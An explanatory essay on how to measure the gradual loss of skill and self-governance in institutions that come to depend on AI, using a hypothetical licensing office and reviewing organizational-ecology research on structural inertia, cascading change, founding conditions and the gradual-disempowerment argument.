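# Measuring slow erosion of human institutions under increasing AI dependence

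## What institutional erosion is and why it is hard to measure

Institutional erosion happens when an agency, court, profession or other lasting body gradually loses the ability to do its work and govern itself. The body keeps its name, budget and legal powers, and may issue decisions faster than before, but its people become less able to make those decisions, judge them or change how they are made. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem urgent because AI systems now do much of the reading, drafting and sorting that staff used to learn their jobs by doing.

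Whether anyone could notice such a loss in time to reverse it depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions. Used loosely, "decline" and "dependence" can each refer to several things that can move in opposite directions. The example of an imaginary licensing office shows how they differ.

### A licensing office and its new system

Suppose a government office licenses childminders. Its forty caseworkers each decide about 250 applications a year, or 10,000 in total. The office then buys an AI system that reads each application, compares it with the rules and drafts a decision with reasons, which a caseworker approves or amends. Five years later, the office has thirty caseworkers and issues 18,000 decisions a year. Most of the experienced caseworkers have retired, their successors have never worked without a draft, and only twelve of the thirty could decide a case without the system.

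The office is an institution, meaning a lasting body or practice with its own rules and purpose. Courts, professions and scientific peer review are institutions too. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, defines an institution as the set of norms and values that circulate in a field such as medicine, and a hospital as an organization that gives those norms material form. The broader sense suits measurement better because organizations have staff lists, error rates and closing dates, which norms mostly lack.

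Institutional capacity is the ability of an institution to carry out its functions to its own standard. If the office's standard is a lawful decision with reasons the applicant can follow, only those of the 18,000 decisions that meet it count toward the office's capacity. Unaided capacity is the capacity that remains when the AI is unavailable or wrong. AI dependence is how much output would fall if the office withdrew the AI. The table compares the office with a hypothetical version of it that bought the same system but kept up the skills of all forty caseworkers.

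| | Before the AI | Five years on, skills kept | Five years on, skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Able to decide a case alone | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Decisions a year with the AI off | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| AI dependence | 0% | 44% | 83% |

Dependence rose from zero to 44% in the office that lost no skill, only because the AI added output. A rise in dependence is therefore weak evidence of erosion. The fall in unaided capacity from 10,000 decisions to 3,000 is much better evidence, but it measures only what the office can do when the AI is unavailable. Caseworkers also need to notice when the AI is running but wrong, which is a separate ability and harder to measure.

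Self-governance is the practical ability of an institution's members to set its aims, check its decisions and change its arrangements. The office's director has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would leave some 15,000 applicants a year without an answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, explains that an organization can keep both legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it harder and harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Its proposed test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". It does not treat the outcome as inevitable, since fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed switchover procedures all make interruption easier.

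Being able to work without AI helps an institution govern itself but does not guarantee that it will. An office of forty caseworkers who could all do their jobs unaided would still have lost some control if the software vendor decided how heavily an old criminal conviction counts against an applicant and nobody in the office could change that setting.

### Why the usual figures look healthy

Offices of this kind report their output, its cost and, recently, how widely they use AI. All of these figures would improve even as staff lost their skills. Output rose by 80%, and if a caseworker costs $60,000 a year and the software $600,000, the cost per decision fell from $240 to about $133. Cutting training saves more money immediately, but the resulting shortage of skilled people becomes visible only when experienced staff retire or the system fails.

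Quality records can mislead more badly. Suppose that in its first year the system drafted 12,000 decisions, of which 4% were wrong, and caseworkers caught 90% of the wrong ones. They made 432 corrections, and 48 wrong decisions reached applicants. By the fifth year, only 2% of the system's 18,000 drafts are wrong, but caseworkers catch just 30% of those. They make 108 corrections, and 252 wrong decisions reach applicants. Because the correction log doesn't distinguish better drafting from worse checking, a manager would reasonably credit improved software for the 75% drop in corrections, even though the number of wrong decisions reaching applicants has risen about fivefold.

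In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger objects that many proposals for tracking people's loss of influence to AI do not distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all of their code, he points out, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would consider the change good. In the licensing office, a report that 95% of cases pass through the system does not show whether caseworkers read each draft against the file or just click "approve". Krueger would supplement adoption counts with other evidence, such as interviews with users and trials that send reviewers examples they ought to flag.

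The objection seems right, and it also applies when adoption is low. An office that used AI for only a tenth of its cases could still lose a great deal if those were the difficult cases that recruits used to learn from.

Few institutions have measured the loss directly, so people who model it borrow numbers from elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year. It supports the figure with research that found 5–15% knowledge loss during outsourcing and a study that measured 10–15% skill loss per month among people relying on AI. None of this research measured agencies or courts, and the findings differ widely. A loss of 10% a month, if it continued, would remove about 72% in a year. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15% a year. If capacity shrank by a constant share each year, it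 would halve in about 23 years at 3%, a little over 8 years at 8% and a little over 4 years at 15%. The borrowed figures cannot establish which rate applies, so they leave open whether an institution would have about 4 years to respond or 23.

### Obsolete skills and lost judgement

An institution can lose a skill without being harmed. Caseworkers who once worked out licence fees by hand now let software do it, and the skill they gave up is of no further use. It is harder to say what makes other losses different. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that a task is obsolete, that a skill is obsolete, and that the practice through which people acquired a capacity is obsolete. A physician may stop calculating risk scores by hand, but still needs to notice when a score is clinically implausible. If physicians learned to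 notice this by doing the calculations, then giving them up also removes that training.

Yao calls the harmful case "capacity dissolution", in which decisions and documents are still produced but the ability to explain, contest or repair them fades. This is narrower than deskilling, which is a reduced ability to do a task independently, and it differs from automation complacency, which is relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Capacity dissolution can begin even while specialists keep the relevant skill, the system performs well and a formal right of appeal exists, if people no longer develop the judgement needed to make a challenge effective.

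This gives the licensing office a usable way to tell which skills it must keep. Its staff can forget how to format a decision letter without much harm. But the office has a problem if no caseworker can tell an applicant why she failed the suitability test, recognize a draft that misreads the rule, or rework the procedure when the legislature changes the law. According to Yao, the problem also compounds, because each successful delegation removes another chance for people to practise the judgement they need to oversee delegation.

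An advantage of Yao's argument is that it still applies as AI models improve. Yao holds that even if a system executed every specified task flawlessly, someone would still have to decide what the system is for and answer for the results. However, the work is conceptual. Yao lists five capacities that institutions should preserve (setting ends, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising a practice, and taking part in it) but states plainly that they are not an empirically validated scale, so the list suggests what to measure without providing a way to measure it.

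### Why people fear slow loss

The loss of skill in one licensing office is a nuisance, but the larger fear is that the same thing happens across a whole society, and that by then the people affected have no leverage to undo it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Following the social scientist Charles Tilly, they attribute much of the growth of responsive government to this reliance, because states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

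Institutions tend to be less responsive to people they need less. One example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue or similar income rather than on taxing its citizens, so it can give their interests less attention. If AI came to supply most of the labour, revenue and policing, ordinary states would drift toward the same condition without anybody planning it. Competition would add to the pressure, since governments and firms that resisted relying on AI would fall behind those that did not. The drift might look like success, with growing GDP, less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services.

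The rentier state is the argument's best evidence, but it is an analogy, and even oil states need human police and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of human participation is hard to appreciate because "we have never seen its absence". They propose some metrics, such as AI's share of GDP, but acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point. The loss they describe also differs from the one in the licensing office. An agency could keep all its skills and still stop serving applicants because it was no longer obliged to, and tests of staff ability would not detect the change.

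Hartzog and Silbey make a stronger claim about a smaller target. They hold that AI damages civic institutions when it works as designed, whatever anyone intends, and they call current systems "a death sentence" for them. They trace the damage to three features of the design:

- AI invites people to hand over tasks that demand skill. When it is right, staff lose practice and stop passing on what they know, and when it is wrong, someone has to spend effort repairing the mistake.
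- Automated decisions bury an institution's rules inside software and remove the moments at which a person might have questioned them. Their example of such a moment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of American missiles.
- AI takes the place of dealings between colleagues. In a study they cite, half of the people who received poor AI-generated work from a co-worker came to see that co-worker as less capable.

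Each of these mechanisms is plausible, and the first two are at work in the licensing office. Critics have questioned the step from "plausible" to "death sentence." Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* includes the abstract of a reply by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. He argues that Hartzog and Silbey measure AI against institutions as they ought to function, when real courts and universities already fall well short. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both pieces for the online law journal Jotwell in April 2026, finds that reply somewhat beside the point because he sees the original article's value in its attention to institutions as social processes. But Horwitz also thinks the decline began earlier, and suggests that AI may be accelerating it.

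Anyone trying to measure erosion has to face Perlman's question. If nobody recorded how many caseworkers could decide a case alone before the AI arrived, a low number afterwards is weak evidence of erosion, because the number may always have been low.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička finds both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sociologically thin, because in them feedback only reinforces the danger, the public stays passive, and AI spreads at much the same pace everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it in incompatible ways. Jedlička thinks history suggests a more turbulent course: English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and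 American screenwriters have more recently struck for rules on AI.

Jedlička argues well against treating a smooth, worldwide slide as the default, but the argument is weaker against the idea that particular institutions can erode unnoticed. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios "for an extended period" before unrest interrupted them, and a licensing office could lose its skilled staff in that time. The examples of resistance also involve harms that people could see, chiefly threats to their livelihoods. People are unlikely to protest the loss of skilled staff at a licensing office if its queues are getting shorter. If public reaction limits gradual disempowerment, it does so only where people can tell that something is going wrong, so measurement matters more on Jedlička's account than on the one it criticizes.

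### Hazard rates, lead times and false alarms

Most of the remaining terms come from the statistics of failure. A hazard rate is the chance that an organization fails in a short period, given that it has survived so far. If 10 of 200 licensing offices close in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 5%. If 19 of the remaining 190 close in the second year, the rate doubles to 10%. Because the rate is calculated only from offices that have survived so far, it shows whether the danger to them is rising or falling, which a running total of closures does not. In symbols, if T is the time of failure, the hazard rate at time t is the probability that T falls between t and t + Δt, given that T is at least t, divided by Δt, as Δt shrinks toward zero.

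A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the loss it should warn of, and the lead time is the interval between the warning and the loss. In the licensing office, the backlog after a system failure can't serve as a warning because the loss has already happened. The share of new recruits who have decided a case without a draft might be a leading indicator, though that is a guess until someone checks it against offices that did lose capacity. Lead time has to be compared with the time a remedy takes. If a caseworker needs two years to learn the job, six months' notice is too short.

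A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a loss. When losses are rare, even a fairly good indicator can give more false alarms than correct warnings. Suppose that 10 of the 200 offices will fail next year, and that an indicator flags 8 of those 10 but also 19 of the 190 sound ones. Although it flags only a tenth of the sound offices, 19 of its 27 warnings are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on the response to a warning. Inspecting 19 sound offices for an afternoon each is tolerable, but suspending the AI system in all 19 probably is not.

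All of this assumes that failure happens on a specific date, as closure does. Erosion generally has no such date, so anyone who wants to calculate a hazard rate for it must first pick a threshold, such as the day on which the office could no longer handle its urgent cases with the AI off. They must also have been measuring when the office crossed that threshold.

### What organizational ecology studies

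Organizational ecology is the study of how populations of organizations, such as all the newspapers in a region, change through foundings, failures and transformation. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, proposed it as an alternative to the then dominant view that organizations survive by adapting. It argues that organizations face strong pressures against changing their structure, so competition and selection explain much of what had been attributed to adaptation. Populations change because some organizations die and different ones replace them. The field works with large numbers of organizations whose failures have known dates. Any claim about early warning needs such data, which the study of AI dependence mostly lacks. The field's methods are harder to apply to a licensing office, which has no competitors and may go on for decades after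 it has lost the ability to do its work. But organizational ecologists also study structural inertia, the tendency of organizations to keep their core features and the risk they run when they change them. This work is relevant to a licensing office that hands its casework to an AI system, because casework is close to its core.

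## Newspapers, airlines and charities: what happens to organizations that change their core

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) argues that an organization becomes more likely to fail when it changes its core. If that is right, an institution that hands its central work to an AI system takes a risk when it adopts the system and another if it later tries to remove it. Researchers have tested this theory of structural inertia on charities, airlines and newspapers, and their results only partly agree.

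### Why the organizations that survive are hard to change

The argument starts from the premise that people want organizations to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers what it promised, on time and at the promised quality. An accountable one can document how it used its resources and which rules led to a decision. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) illustrates reliability with Eastern Airlines' shuttle service, which guaranteed every passenger a seat. On June 12, 1961, Eastern provided an extra aircraft for one passenger because the scheduled flight was full, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. Accountability matters most where the service is risky. A hospital can't promise that every patient will recover, but it can show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures.

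An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it works in much the same way from day to day, so it formalizes its goals and standardizes its routines. Staff come to benefit from these arrangements and defend them, which makes the organization hard to change. Because members, investors and clients prefer dependable organizations, less dependable ones fail more often, and the survivors are disproportionately those that resist change. On this account, inertia is a side effect of the dependability that helped the organization survive, and need not be a sign of bad management.

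Hannan and Freeman also treat inertia as relative, calling an organization highly inert when it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change. By this definition, a court that takes five years to revise its procedures would be inert if its clerks' software changed every six months, but not if the relevant law changed every twenty years.

The selection argument complicates the measurement of inertia, because average inertia in a population can rise even if no single organization becomes harder to change. Suppose a population has 50 rigid organizations and 50 flexible ones, and over ten years 10% of the rigid ones and 40% of the flexible ones fail. The survivors are 45 rigid and 30 flexible organizations, so the rigid share has risen from 50% to 60%. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a general version of this result, in which the median level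 of inertia in a closed population rises over time.

*Age-Related Structural Inertia*, a manuscript from 2014, therefore defines the ageing of an individual organization separately, as a decline in the maximum speed at which it could change. An organization may change much more slowly than it could, because managers who expect stable conditions may leave things alone. The manuscript attributes the decline to people growing attached to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. Even with steady staff turnover, average exposure to the existing arrangements rises as an organization ages. The resulting resistance slows change, which lengthens exposure further. A reanalysis of patents held by biotechnology firms found that older firms did move more slowly into new areas. But patents record how far a firm moved, and inferring how far it could have moved requires further assumptions. Similarly,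 the record of an office that has never tried to work without its AI can't show whether the office could do so.

### Core and peripheral features

Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to be strongest in four core features:

- the organization's mission
- its form of authority
- its basic technology, including its infrastructure and the skills of its members
- its marketing strategy, meaning broadly which clients it serves and how it attracts resources

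They thought the mission was the hardest of these to change and the marketing strategy the easiest. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures or directors shared with other firms, protect the core or connect it to the outside world. In their example, a university changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. The curriculum is part of the university's identity and determines how it distributes resources.

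Changing the core should be dangerous because it makes an organization less reliable for a while. New organizations tend to fail at higher rates than old ones. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) attributes this partly to staff who are still learning their roles and partly to the difficulty of winning clients from established competitors. An old organization that changes its core loses some of the routines and relationships that made it safer, so its risk of failure moves back toward that of a new one. If 10% of new organizations and 2% of twenty-year-old ones failed each year, a complete reset would return a twenty-year-old organization's annual risk to 10%. Peripheral changes should have little or no effect on this risk.

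### What the tests found

Singh, Tucker and Meinhard studied whether age slows change in 389 voluntary social service organizations in Toronto between 1970 and 1982. As Singh and Lumsden describe it, the first analysis went against inertia theory, since every feature studied changed more often as organizations aged. The researchers then adjusted for the time since each organization's last change, because another change becomes more likely as time passes. After this adjustment, older organizations changed core features such as their sponsor less often, and peripheral features such as their chief executive more often.

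The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern depends on the adjustment. Kelly and Amburgey, citing the same study, report that core change became more likely with age. Results from other populations are mixed. According to Singh and Lumsden, older health maintenance organizations took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status, while semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategies as they aged. The semiconductor result is weak evidence against inertia, since a company can keep moving away from its starting point even as it changes more slowly.

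The theory also predicts that changing the core makes an organization more likely to fail. Singh, House and Tucker tested this in an earlier study of Toronto charities. According to Kelly and Amburgey's summary, charities that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, those that changed their goals or structure were not, and those that changed their chief executive were less likely to. The finding on goals fits poorly with the theory, which puts goals at the centre of the core. Heather Haveman's study of California savings and loan associations also had mixed results, with three kinds of core change raising the risk of failure and five making no difference.

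Kelly and Amburgey's own test used US airlines. From June 1962 to June 1985, they followed 136 of the 178 carriers that the government had certificated by 1985, leaving out those without adequate data on size. The government deregulated the industry in October 1978, which should have given airlines a strong reason to change. Kelly and Amburgey tracked four kinds of strategic change: moving from a single product, such as passengers, to several; moving from several products to one; diversifying into other businesses; and divesting subsidiaries. The analysis included 62 failures, counting acquisitions as well as closures, and none of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on failure.

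After deregulation, airlines became less likely to diversify or divest, perhaps because the newly opened market gave them better uses for their money. The best predictor of a change was an earlier change of the same type, a pattern that Kelly and Amburgey call momentum.

*Resetting The Clock* (1993), by the same two researchers and William Barnett, found a different result in data on 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure and made another change of the same type more likely. Both effects weakened over time, and the consequences of a change also depended on when in the newspaper's life it came.

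| Population | Changes that raised the risk of failure | Changes with no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto charities | Service area, sponsor | Goals, structure |
| California savings and loans | Three kinds of core change | Five kinds of core change |
| US airlines | None | Adding products, dropping products, diversifying, divesting |
| Finnish newspapers | A rise immediately after the change, then a decline | |

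In the first three populations, five of the sixteen kinds of core change were associated with a higher risk of failure. If core change were harmless and each test used the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear dangerous by chance. Some core changes are therefore probably dangerous, but the results don't support the rule that changing any core feature endangers an organization.

### Why the results disagree

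The timing of the risk probably explains part of the difference between newspapers and airlines. In the newspapers, the risk rose immediately after a change and then faded. Kelly and Amburgey counted how many changes an airline had made so far, which gives a change from fifteen years ago the same weight as one from last month. If a change raised an airline's annual risk of failure from 4% to 8% for one year, and the risk then returned to 4%, the average over ten years would be 4.4%. A study with 62 failures would have little chance of distinguishing that from 4%.

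The airline study also recorded few events, with only ten cases of airlines narrowing their corporate activities by divesting. Divesting was associated with a higher estimated risk of failure, but the estimate was only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a considerable one. The non-significant result therefore does not show that divesting had no effect.

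A deeper problem is that a failure rate combines two effects that later researchers learned to separate. The first comes from the process of changing. People have to learn new routines, rebuild relationships and take time away from their normal work, which should make failure more likely whatever the change is. The second comes from the content of the change, meaning the difference between the old arrangement and the new one, and it may help or hurt. A newspaper that moves from weekly to daily publication might struggle with printing schedules for a year and then gain readers for a decade. If the two effects roughly cancel out over the period of a study, the change will look harmless even though the first year was dangerous.

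Organizations also choose when to change. A failing one may change in desperation and a prosperous one may expand because it has spare resources, so change can look more dangerous or safer than it is. Kelly and Amburgey did not account for airlines' performance or spare resources, and listed both as topics for future work. They also suggest that organizations that change repeatedly may develop routines for doing it, so that later changes disrupt them less.

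Finally, Kelly and Amburgey point out that their airline study tested changes in only one of the four core features, strategy, and not in goals, authority or technology. They also left out some of the largest changes that followed deregulation, such as the move from linear routes to hub-and-spoke networks. Their null result therefore offers little reassurance to an institution that is changing its basic technology.

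### How one change forces others

Researchers disagree about which features are core. Kelly and Amburgey count the Toronto charities' changes of structure as core, while Singh and Lumsden count structure as peripheral. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003), in *Cascading Organizational Change*, note that researchers have claimed a very wide variety of features as core, and they now consider the list of core features "ad hoc and underdeveloped". They instead define a change as significant if it puts other parts of the organization in breach of the rules and if repairing those breaches forces further changes.

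Hannan and colleagues model an organization as a set of units, some of which set rules that bind others. For example, the casework unit in the licensing office might start using AI drafts and require anyone who amends a decision to do so inside the new system. The appeals unit, which has always amended decisions on paper, would then be breaking the rules without having changed anything it does. They call this an induced violation. Moving the appeals unit's work into the system would put the archive's filing rules out of date, and the archive's solution would create a problem for the lawyers who prepare court files. The cascade ends when a unit fixes its own violation without creating another.

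Two features of the model help explain why cascades can last longer than anyone intended. First, units look for the nearest adjustment that removes their own problem and take the original change as given. Second, organizations have rules that apply only under certain conditions, and people forget these rules if the conditions do not arise for years. For example, the licensing office might have an old rule that the director must sign any decision a caseworker did not write. The rule had no effect while caseworkers wrote every decision, but AI drafting makes it apply to all 18,000 decisions a year.

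Let p be the probability that changing one unit causes a violation in a unit it directly constrains. A unit's centrality is the expected number of violations from changing it. It equals p times the number of units it constrains directly, plus p² times the number of two-step routes from it, plus p³ times the number of three-step routes, and so on. With p = 0.5, a unit that directly constrains two others has a centrality of 2 × 0.5 = 1. If one of those two also constrains the other, this adds a two-step route and raises the centrality to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

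Intricacy (I) is the average centrality of all the units, which is the expected number of violations when a change starts in a randomly chosen unit. Viscosity (τ) is the average time a unit takes to correct a violation. The expected total time units spend reorganizing is τ × I.

Counting only the calendar months a reorganization takes can leave out much of the time that units spend adjusting to it. If two units each spend three months adjusting at the same time, the organization has spent six unit-months, but only three calendar months have passed. If the second unit has to wait for the first, six calendar months pass for the same six unit-months.

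Reorganizing is harmful in the model because it distracts people from their ordinary work. The expected number of additional missed opportunities is λ × q × τ × I, where λ is the rate at which opportunities reach each unit and q is the added probability that a unit misses one while reorganizing. Missed opportunities slow the growth of an organization's resources, and organizations with fewer resources are more likely to fail. From these assumptions, Hannan and colleagues derive that a change raises the risk of failure more in organizations where the product of intricacy and viscosity is higher.

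A simplified branching calculation shows how sensitive the total is to m, the average number of further changes that each change forces. The calculation is only an illustration and uses no data from the studies. Counting the unit that started the process, the expected number of units that reorganize is 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) when m is below 1.

| Further changes forced by each change | Units that reorganize | Unit-months, at three months each |
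|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |

The small increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the work. If each unit gets two opportunities a month and reorganizing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of missing each one, the organization misses three extra opportunities in the middle row and six in the bottom row.

The model implies that the risk of failure rises throughout a reorganization, whereas most studies find that it jumps when the change happens and then falls. Hannan and colleagues reply that those studies usually record the date of one change, without establishing whether it started a cascade or came in the middle of one, or when the reorganization ended. A falling average risk could therefore combine organizations still in difficulty with others that had finished reorganizing. This explanation is reasonable, but they offer no data to support it, and the whole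 article consists of deductions from assumptions. They also leave out politics, learning and questions of identity, which they acknowledge can delay or prevent change.

A long cascade does not have to be fatal either. General Motors decentralized in 1920 and spent years adjusting its product policy, coordination and finances to match, yet it came to dominate its industry. Alfred Sloan, who devised the plan, later wrote that the company's position would have been different if its competitors had not made serious mistakes of their own. The harm a reorganization does depends partly on what rivals are doing at the time.

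### Why managers underestimate the work

One reason sensible managers make risky core changes is opacity, meaning that they can't see all the connections between units. Suppose head office sets rules for the sales department, whose rules in turn bind the billing department, but head office doesn't know about the second connection. With p = 0.5, it expects a change of its own to cause 0.5 violations, but the correct figure is 0.75. It will probably also underestimate how long each violation takes to fix, since units can prepare in parallel for problems they foresee but have to deal with surprises as they arise.

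Opacity is most harmful in tightly connected organizations. In the branching illustration, if managers believed that each change would force 0.8 others but the true figure was 0.9, they would budget for 15 unit-months and need 30.

Xerox had an experience of this kind in 1999. While its profits were rising, the company merged 36 billing centres into three and, at the same time, reassigned 15,000 salespeople from geographical territories to industries. Billing errors multiplied, and sales staff spent much of their time fixing them instead of learning their new jobs and meeting their new customers. Within 18 months the losses were so large that the recently appointed chief executive had lost his job. New competitors had entered the market in the same period, so the reorganization wasn't the only cause. But the two changes made each other harder to carry out, and management seems not to have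 anticipated this.

Hannan and colleagues also deduce that selection favours inertia more strongly in populations where organizations are more intricate and more opaque. In such organizations, reluctance to change the core may be reasonable because nobody can estimate the costs.

### When an AI system changes the core

The licensing office's AI system changes the office's core under Hannan and Freeman's original definition, which includes basic technology. Basic technology covers the skills of an organization's members, and most of the office's technology was its caseworkers' ability to decide applications. If caseworkers approve drafts without reading the files, practical authority has also moved, even though the organization chart looks the same. Software that only formats letters or books meetings would be peripheral.

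The cascade criterion is more useful in less obvious cases because an evaluator can count the units that would have to change if a tool were removed. An AI tool that summarizes documents for one team is peripheral if the team could drop it without any other unit having to change. The same tool is part of the core once the appeals unit relies on its summaries, the training unit has stopped teaching recruits to write their own, and the archive no longer keeps the full documents. This shift can happen without any new purchase or announcement, so an office that classified the tool only when it arrived would probably have the wrong classification later.

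The cascade model starts with a change to an organization's formal rules, so it does not cover cases where individual employees begin using AI for parts of their work without any such change. In these cases no unit breaks any rules, nobody reorganizes, and the office's figures show no disruption even as its dependence on AI grows. The lack of disruption is therefore not evidence that the adoption is safe.

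The harm that inertia theory describes also comes from reorganizing, and should fade once the new arrangements settle. Loss of skill would begin after that, when people have stopped practising. The theory can help predict how disruptive it will be to adopt an AI system and how hard it will be to remove, but it is of little use for understanding an office that reorganizes without trouble and whose staff then slowly forget how to decide a case.

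### Predictions for adopting AI and for removing it

None of the studies above involved AI, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them.

When an institution hands a core function to AI, problems should begin soon after the change, and many of them should appear outside the unit that adopted the system. In the licensing office, this would mean missed deadlines in appeals or confusion in the archive while casework speeds up. For a public office, backlogs, complaints and overturned decisions would be better measures than closure, along with a record of which units had to rewrite their procedures and how long each took. Because of opacity, the total time should usually exceed the plan, and by more in institutions whose units depend heavily on one another.

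One handover to AI should also make another more likely, particularly in the following months. Both the airlines and the newspapers showed this kind of momentum, though some organizations may simply be more inclined to change than others, which would produce a similar pattern. An evaluator could record when an institution hands over each function and check whether the intervals shorten. If they do, one decision may be leading to the next, and the institution could reasonably require a fresh review before each handover.

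The Toronto results suggest that old institutions will adopt AI first in peripheral work, such as scheduling or correspondence, and late in their core functions. This is the least certain of the predictions because the Toronto finding depended heavily on a statistical adjustment. If the prediction is right, low use of AI in the core work of an old court or agency is a poor guide to how much its other units already rely on it.

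Removing an AI system is likely to be harder than adopting it, because removal is itself a core change. Other units have adapted to the system and written rules around it, and taking it away puts them in breach of those rules. Hannan and colleagues observe that restoring the previous state is often extremely difficult, since the chain of adjustments may run in only one direction. An institution that withdraws its AI should therefore expect a second period of raised risk rather than a return to its earlier safety.

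Removing the AI should also get harder with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the licensing office adopted its system, each change forced 0.5 others and each unit needed three months to adjust, for a total of 6 unit-months. Five years later, more procedures rely on the drafts, so each change forces 0.8 others. Units also take six months to adjust, because fewer people remember the manual method and those who have always worked with drafts see no reason to stop. Removal would then take 30 unit-months, five times as much as adoption. Half-forgotten rules would add to the difficulty. For example, a rule that two caseworkers must agree before refusing an applicant might have gone unused for years. It would apply again on the first day without the AI, when the office would have too few qualified people to follow it.

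One possible leading indicator, then, is the number of written procedures, across all units, that take the AI's output as an input. This number is easy to count and should rise before removing the AI becomes impractical. However, it would miss informal reliance, and it shows only what would have to change, not how quickly staff could change it. To measure that speed, the office would have to switch the system off for a limited period and record which units had to adjust and how long they took. If offices that had used the same system for five years adjusted as quickly and cheaply as offices that had used it for one, the prediction of growing inertia would be wrong.

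## Founding cohorts of organizations and entry cohorts of staff

An institution can go back to working without AI only if it once worked that way. A licensing office that opened in 2026 using AI for drafting would have no manual procedure to restore and perhaps no staff who remembered one. Its ability to work without AI might never fall, because it was low from the first day. An evaluator can detect this weakness only by comparing the office with others that started under different conditions, or by comparing staff who joined it at different times.

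### How founding conditions persist

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that organizations keep features they acquired from the conditions of their founding, an idea known as imprinting. In Singh and Lumsden's summary, the surrounding society influences the processes a new organization adopts, and those processes then become established and resist change. Imprinting explains which arrangements an organization is stuck with when structural inertia makes change difficult.

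Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan studied a founding condition that is easy to count, the number of similar organizations already operating. They proposed in 1989 that organizations founded in crowded periods fail at higher rates at every later age, and found support for it. One reason is that organizations that start amid strong competition can't spare the resources to formalize their routines, which leaves them weaker competitors from then on. Another is that newcomers settle for poorer markets at the margins and commit themselves to staying there. Even a modest difference in failure rates adds up if it persists. With an annual failure risk of 5%, about 60% of organizations survive ten years, and with a risk of 6.5% only 51% do.

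A similar argument to the one about scarcity plausibly applies to an office that opens with AI. If software drafts the decisions from the start, the office has little reason to spend money working out how a person would make them, and it may never do so later. This is only an analogy, since the ecologists measured crowding, not technology.

The evidence on crowding has also become more mixed. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, thought the founding effect might be the most robust part of the theory, though rarely strong enough to explain a collapse like that of American car makers, whose number fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. Oertel (2014), in *Density imprints and organisations' survival chances*, lists four studies that found no such effect and two in which organizations founded in crowded periods survived better.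 *The Consequents of Organizer Ecologies* reports that a growing number of studies fail to support the prediction.

Oertel suspected that the effect depends on what earlier organizations left behind, and tested this on firms founded in the East German state of Thuringia between 1990 and 2005. New hotels and transport companies could draw on routines and trained staff from the socialist period. New insurance brokers mostly could not, because East Germany had only two insurers, both state-owned, and their employees' knowledge was nearly useless in a competitive market. Crowding at founding reduced survival overall, but it did less harm in the unfamiliar industries. Oertel's explanation is that a crowd of similar firms also gives newcomers examples to learn from, which matters more when nobody has done the work before. If this is right, the effects of founding an institution around AI will probably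 vary by field, because a new court could borrow rules and experienced judges from older courts, while a new kind of regulator would have no such predecessors.

### Why failure rates change with age

Comparing cohorts also requires some idea of the effect of age alone. New organizations fail more often than older ones, partly because their staff are inexperienced and they lack clients. Stinchcombe called this the liability of newness. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, adds that the work of founding is risky too. Writing a business plan may reveal that the venture can't pay for itself, and a failed application for legal approval may send its backers elsewhere.

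Failure does not always become less likely with age, however. Some populations have a "liability of adolescence", in which new organizations live for a while on their initial money and goodwill, and the risk of failure peaks when these run out. In others the risk rises late in life. Researchers explain this either by senescence, in which an organization accumulates rules and entrenched leaders until it works less well, or by obsolescence, in which its surroundings change and it doesn't keep up. Ruef points out that in a society that stands still, senescence would still add risk but obsolescence would not.

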